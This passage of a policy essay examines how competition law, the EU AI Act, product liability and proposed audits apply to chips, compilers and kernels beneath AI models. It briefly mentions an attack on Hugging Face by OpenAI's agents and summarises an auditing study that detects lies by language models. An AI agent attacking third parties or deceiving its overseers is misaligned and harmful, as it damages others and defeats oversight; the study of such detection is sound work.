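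Formal conditions would also last longer than a promise in a blog post. Huang's resignation in November 2026 raised doubts about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models, according to Pragya in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. He had returned by the time he testified to the Senate in December. Nvidia's commitment to Hugging Face shouldn't depend on who runs the company, and a binding condition would remain in force when the leadership changed.

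More suppliers also mean more work for testers. With 3 frameworks, 4 serving programs and 2 kinds of chip, there are up to 24 combinations to check, and a third kind of chip adds 12 more. A tester who can afford 12,000 prompts could try 500 on each of the 24 combinations but only 333 on each of the 36. For a fault that affects one answer in 200 on a single combination, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from

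$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.995^{333} \approx 81\%.$$

A tester can recover some of this loss by comparing platforms, which requires only one alternative to Nvidia. The first alternative therefore improves safety far more than the tenth. Common formats such as safetensors also help, because every chip can load the same file and testers need to check the format only once.

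Another limitation is that investigations are slow. The French investigation took almost three years, and a contested decision could take another year or more, while compiler updates arrive every few weeks. Merger review suits safety better because the authority acts before the purchase is complete, when the buyer has the most reason to accept conditions.

Governments can use that leverage for other purposes. Huang confirmed to the Senate in December that Nvidia had made a "nonpublic agreement" with China not to transfer certain critical technology to the United States, as a condition of buying Mellanox. It isn't clear whether this is one of the two secret conditions, or which technology it covers. A merger condition can evidently control how a chip company uses its technology, so a government could write one about safety. But if the government kept the condition secret, as China did, Nvidia's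 customers couldn't check whether the company was complying.

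## What AI laws and audit proposals require below the model

Competition authorities can help keep a second chip on the market, but they don't check whether either chip computes correctly. AI safety laws come closer to doing this, though most place their duties on the company that develops a model or sells a finished system. They treat the makers of chips, compilers and frameworks mainly as suppliers, whose obligations depend on contracts, licences and, after an accident, the courts.

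### Written agreements under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and many that form part of a medical device. The "provider", usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must manage the risks, test the system's accuracy and keep monitoring it after the sale. Annex IV of the Act also requires the provider to document the intended hardware and the relevant versions of software and firmware. The Act therefore nominally covers the layers below the model, but a provider may know only a compiler's version number.

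Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The article doesn't mention compilers or kernel libraries, but a compiler is a tool and a kernel library is a component in the ordinary sense of these words.

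Suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. On a full-stack platform, the exemption can cover some pieces of software but not others that work with them as one unit. Google would have no obligation to a provider for JAX or the open core of XLA, but the exemption doesn't cover the closed TPU part of the compiler. Similarly, it covers Nvidia's open CUTLASS but not its closed cuBLAS. The exemption makes some sense because a provider can read open code for itself, but an open licence doesn't entitle the provider to a warning when someone finds a fault.

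It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the duty goes. Suppose a hospital supplier buys access to a model from one company, which rents accelerators from a second, which uses a compiler from a third. Read literally, the article might require a separate agreement with each. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers this unworkable, because the provider often can't identify its suppliers' suppliers, and they may not know that anyone uses their product in a high-risk system. He would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning that system. Each of them would then collect what it needed from its own suppliers. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the project, but the views are his own.)

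Schnurr's chain is more practical, but it is weakest at the bottom of the stack. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses duties further up the supply chain, which depend on the suppliers' own contracts. In the example, the compiler's maker would owe the hospital supplier nothing under the article, and the company renting out the accelerators might have no right to the information either. Integration helps because a provider that rents TPUs directly from Google has a contract with the company that designed the chip and wrote the compiler.

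Schnurr reads the article as requiring a covered supplier to share only the information the provider needs to meet a specific legal duty. On this reading, the more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider can reasonably request. Compilers deserve close attention by this standard, as the TPU fault that degraded Claude showed.

When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Article 25(4) has no such list for agreements about tools, but a similar one would work for a compiler. A provider using the compiler would want to know the numerical faults found in each version, get notice before an update, and have the right to stay on a version it has tested. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary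 model terms for such agreements, which could sensibly include these points.

None of this is urgent for suppliers yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

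### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The European Commission has a more direct power over general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and Gemini. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API (a connection for other programs) or other technical means, including source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). The power took effect on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*).

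An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for these evaluations and for fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, among other subjects. Under Article 2 of the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, access may extend to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can therefore examine a deployed system instead of a copy of the weights on a laboratory computer.

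But the Commission has to send its request to the model's provider. A company that rents its accelerators can show the experts its serving software and settings, but it can't hand over compiler source code it doesn't have. Google could hand it over for Gemini, because it owns both the model and the compiler. The wording leaves open whether "source code" includes the compiler's, and Google would have good reason to argue that it doesn't.

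The Commission also can't use Article 92 for routine inspections. It may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. A compiler fault that made answers slightly worse for ten days would probably not justify an evaluation on either ground.

### A compiler fault in a certified medical system

Suppose a company sells a certified system that reads chest scans and flags collapsed lungs. The system runs on accelerators rented from a company that also supplies the compiler and updates it automatically. After one update, the compiled program loses the highest score at certain batch sizes, even though the model's weights are the same ones that passed certification. The system then fails to flag a collapsed lung, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers a lasting injury.

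| Who owes | To whom | What | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Patient | Compensation | Product Liability Directive |
| Compiler maker | Patient | Compensation, if the compiler was defective | Product Liability Directive |
| Compiler maker | Device maker | A share of the compensation | National law and their contract |
| Compiler maker | Device maker | Information, access and help | Article 25(4), from August 2028 |
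| Device maker | Health authority | A report and a correction | Medical device law |
| Compiler maker | Its other customers | A warning, if their contracts require one | Contract |

The Article 25(4) entry is the least certain. In December 2025 the Commission proposed leaving most requirements for medical devices to medical device law, so the AI Act would no longer impose those requirements directly.

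The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If the defect is in a component, the component's maker is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, provided that the component was added under the manufacturer's control. This includes updates that the manufacturer authorised. The injured person can therefore claim the whole sum from either company, but can collect it only once.

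In its licence for the CUDA toolkit, Nvidia has long warned customers that it has not tested the software for medical or other life-critical uses and accepts no liability for them. Such a clause might help a supplier in a dispute with a medical device maker, but it wouldn't stop a European patient from suing the supplier.

The directive's open-source exemption also differs from the AI Act's. It covers free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company publishes part of its compiler but also supplies that part with a paid computing service, the part could be exempt from Article 25(4) and still expose the company to the patient's claim.

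The patient's main difficulty is evidence, because he can't tell a compiler fault from a poor model. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that couldn't find its own recording, as happened to Tesla in Florida, would risk this presumption even if it had only been careless. The patient's lawyers would be wise to sue both the device maker and the compiler maker, because the first may know when the compiler changed but the second holds the bug reports.

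The compiler maker has two plausible defences. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time, but this is hard to maintain if a comparison with an ordinary CPU would have revealed it. It can also blame the device maker's design. Claude's problems on TPUs suggest how a court might divide such cases. Approximate top-k returned results it should never have returned, which looks like a compiler defect. The number-format mismatch came from a setting that worked as Google intended, so a court might blame the engineers who built on it.

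The companies then have to divide the bill. Let the damages be $D$, the compiler maker's share of responsibility $s$, and the limit on its liability in the contract $L$. If the device maker pays the patient, it recovers

$$\min(sD,\ L).$$

In an invented example, damages are €900,000, the compiler maker is responsible for 70 percent of the harm, and its liability to the device maker is limited to €200,000. The compiler maker's share would be €630,000, but the device maker recovers only €200,000 and bears the other €700,000, although it was responsible for 30 percent. A national court might refuse to enforce an unfair limit, but a small device maker couldn't count on that.

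In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) offer a theory about AI agents that also fits this outcome. They argue that dividing technical work among suppliers doesn't necessarily divide responsibility. When results are costly to verify and responsibility is hard to transfer, one firm tends to keep the evidence, the review and the final approval. Here, the device maker can't transfer responsibility for the scan to the company that supplies its compiler.

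Medical device law requires the device maker to report a serious incident within 15 days, and sooner if a patient has died, but the compiler maker has no such duty. If another company's stroke detector uses the same compiler, neither the AI Act nor the directive requires anyone to warn that company directly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers chips, firmware and compilers, but it deals with weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and an ordinary numerical fault usually isn't one.

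### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law does not require developers to show that the chips performed the training operations correctly.

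*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. A company that tested refusals on its production platform after every compiler update could include this practice in its published framework, and officials could then check that it was doing so. The law doesn't require companies to commit to this testing.

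Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition is narrow: it centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and excludes some behaviour during evaluations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting. A compiler fault that weakened a model's refusals for a week would be very unlikely to qualify unless someone was seriously harmed.

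New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, follows a similar design but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, and California added laws on auditors in 2026. Independent audits could eventually extend American law to the lower layers. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published safety policy will have no reason to examine the compiler unless the policy mentions it.

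The White House accord of September 2026 is unusual because a chip company signed it. According to NDTV, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If Nvidia's auditor examined how the company finds and reports compiler faults, the accord would do more to address this problem than any of the state laws. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it.

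David Widder, who studies AI supply chains at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the industry will police itself. In Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026), he recalls that Nike responded to child labour by saying, in his paraphrase, that it had told the contractor not to use it. He also notes that Nvidia invests in its own customers, who then buy more of its chips. An investor has less reason than an ordinary supplier to expose a customer's failings, and the customer has less reason to complain about the chips.

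The United States has no national equivalent of the European liability directive. Its product liability law comes mostly from the states, and courts disagree on whether software is a product. Under a widely used rule, the maker of a general-purpose component is liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product. A patient with good evidence of a compiler fault might therefore succeed, but the outcome would be harder to predict than in Europe.

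### How deep the proposed audits go

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for independent audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to assess a whole company by examining its computing hardware as well as its models, systems and governance. They warn that an accurate finding about one component can mislead an auditor about the company, for example if the public model is safe but staff use a riskier one internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

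| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Work on hardware | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | \$300,000 to \$600,000 | Little or none | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | \$1 million or more | Records of how the company divides its computing power | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Detailed accounts of computing use | A compromised hardware supply chain |
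| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Attestation and destructive tests of sample chips | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both are well below the levels that examine chips.

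The proposal treats hardware mainly as something to count and protect. Its auditors would find out how many chips a company has, whether it has hidden a training run and whether a thief could reach the weights. These checks are important, but none would detect a kernel that multiplies incorrectly. The proposal also warns that changes to the deployed system, such as new system prompts, filters and tools, can make an audit out of date. Changes to compilers and number formats aren't among its examples, but they would fit easily. At AAL-2, auditors already check that the model they tested is the one users receive, and they could record the compiler version at the same time.

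AAL-4 is more ambitious, and its cost may be underestimated. Suppose a saboteur has altered a fraction $f$ of a company's chips. If auditors destroy $n$ chips chosen at random and always recognise an altered one, their chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If one chip in a thousand is altered, inspectors need to destroy about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. At an assumed price of \$30,000 a chip, this costs \$90 million. The method works much better if the maker has built the same hidden function into every chip, because any single sample then contains it. The difficulty is then recognising the function among billions of transistors.

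Even at the higher level, attestation depends on the chip's maker, which vouches for the keys. Some methods for giving auditors secure access also depend on the maker. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas on Nvidia's H100 chips so that neither had to reveal its secrets to the other. The trial covered only small systems that were not in production. Both sides could reasonably rely on Nvidia, but an auditor investigating Nvidia couldn't use the arrangement in the same way.

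### What existing audits examine

Published work on AI audits rarely covers layers as far below the model as these proposals do. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed audits that consider how the parts of a system work together. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Nearly two thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 percent cited an established standard or certification.

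Davis and colleagues also report that nearly 75 percent of the audits were internal and that only about a quarter discussed the involvement of outside vendors. These may be the same finding, since 25.9 percent discussed vendors and the "internal" audits may just be the remaining 74.1 percent. An audit that doesn't mention a vendor isn't necessarily internal. Still, only 15 of the 58 documents discussed vendors, which is poor coverage for a technology that depends on parts from different companies.

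Hardware hardly appears in the review's scheme, which divides a system into data, model, output, user interaction, deployment and wider surroundings. The closest match to a compiler check is "compatibility", which was assessed in 10.3 percent of the documents, for instance by confirming that software versions agreed. One audit that Davis and colleagues discuss examined the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This dependence limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

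The review's searches took place in November 2024, so it mostly describes the field before the current wave of laws and proposals. It also excluded formal standards and could easily have missed unpublished private audits. It is good evidence that researchers had neglected suppliers, but weaker evidence about what auditors do today.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies and auditors usually argue about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more data (queries to the model) or more computing power. In each of three simulated audits, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and repeated the audit with different amounts of each resource. If $P(\ell, n, p)$ is the quality of an audit with access $\ell$, data $n$ and computing power $p$, then all the combinations for which

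$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

are equally good. A company that refuses one kind of help could offer another combination with the same value.

The first audit estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers trained. More queries and a larger auditing network reduced the error considerably, but access to the classifiers' internals helped little. This makes sense because the difference in treatment depends on averages of the outputs.

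The second used 1,500 small classifiers and a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the answer to a different question. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An auditor that saw only the final prediction scored 0.5, the same as guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations) raised it further.

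The third looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. More layers added almost nothing on average. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the auditors on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

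The charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen using the test data, so an auditor in practice would probably do somewhat worse. The experiments didn't vary the platform or include access to compilers, kernels or chips. A search for compiler faults might resemble the fairness audit, since checking enough outputs at enough batch sizes should reveal a frequent fault, but finding the cause would still require access to the software. An auditor trained on hidden layers from one platform may need retesting on another, because Cankaya found that library updates could change a model's internal values by several percent.

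Real auditors can get much less access than these experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

### Suppliers' objections

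Trade secrets are the most common reason for refusing access. A compiler's source code, for example, contains years of work on making a chip fast and would be valuable to a rival. Article 25(5) of the AI Act protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, which covers component suppliers, so Schnurr relies on Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, to extend the protection to them.

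The best reply to concerns about trade secrets is that providers and auditors often don't need the source code. A list of known faults reveals little about how a compiler works, and in the lie-detection experiment, access to one hidden layer was nearly as useful as access to all of them. When auditors need secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few of them work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as companies already do when negotiating a merger. Davis and colleagues add that medical device regulators get full access to the systems they audit, so intellectual property need not prevent an audit. This argument is strong against a company that chose to sell medical devices, but weaker against a chip maker whose customer made that choice.

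Security is a better reason for caution, because details of an unrepaired firmware fault could help an attacker, and each extra person who knows them adds to the risk. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party, much as Huawei gave its source code to the centre in Banbury. The third party would check the information and tell the provider only the result. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either route, because it requires the supplier to help the provider. A contract could easily include a third party, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the provider would need official guidance.

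The cost depends heavily on how suppliers answer. If 2,000 providers each sent a compiler maker questions that took 25 hours to answer, the total would be 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff. Suppose the company instead spent 3,000 hours publishing test results and known faults for every version, and this left each provider with only five hours of questions. The total would fall to

$$3{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 5 = 13{,}000 \text{ hours}.$$

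The figures are invented. Schnurr also recommends publishing general, non-sensitive information and clearly stating which versions it covers. Publication would also help smaller customers, including those with no high-risk system and no right to request information.

Makers of general-purpose components also object that they can't foresee every use. The same compiler may be used for both video games and cancer scans, and applying medical rules to every use would make the games more expensive without making them safer. Schnurr would therefore let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use or advertised their product for it.

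That is fair in a market with many suppliers, because a device maker can choose one that accepts medical work. It is much less satisfactory for accelerators, where one company has most of the market. If Nvidia excluded high-risk uses from its ordinary licence, many device makers would have to either rebuild their systems for another chip or continue without the information they needed. Nvidia already offers carmakers certified software with a safety manual, at least for its in-car computers. A similar version of CUDA for medical systems in data centres would let Nvidia charge the customers who need the evidence, without charging people who play video games.
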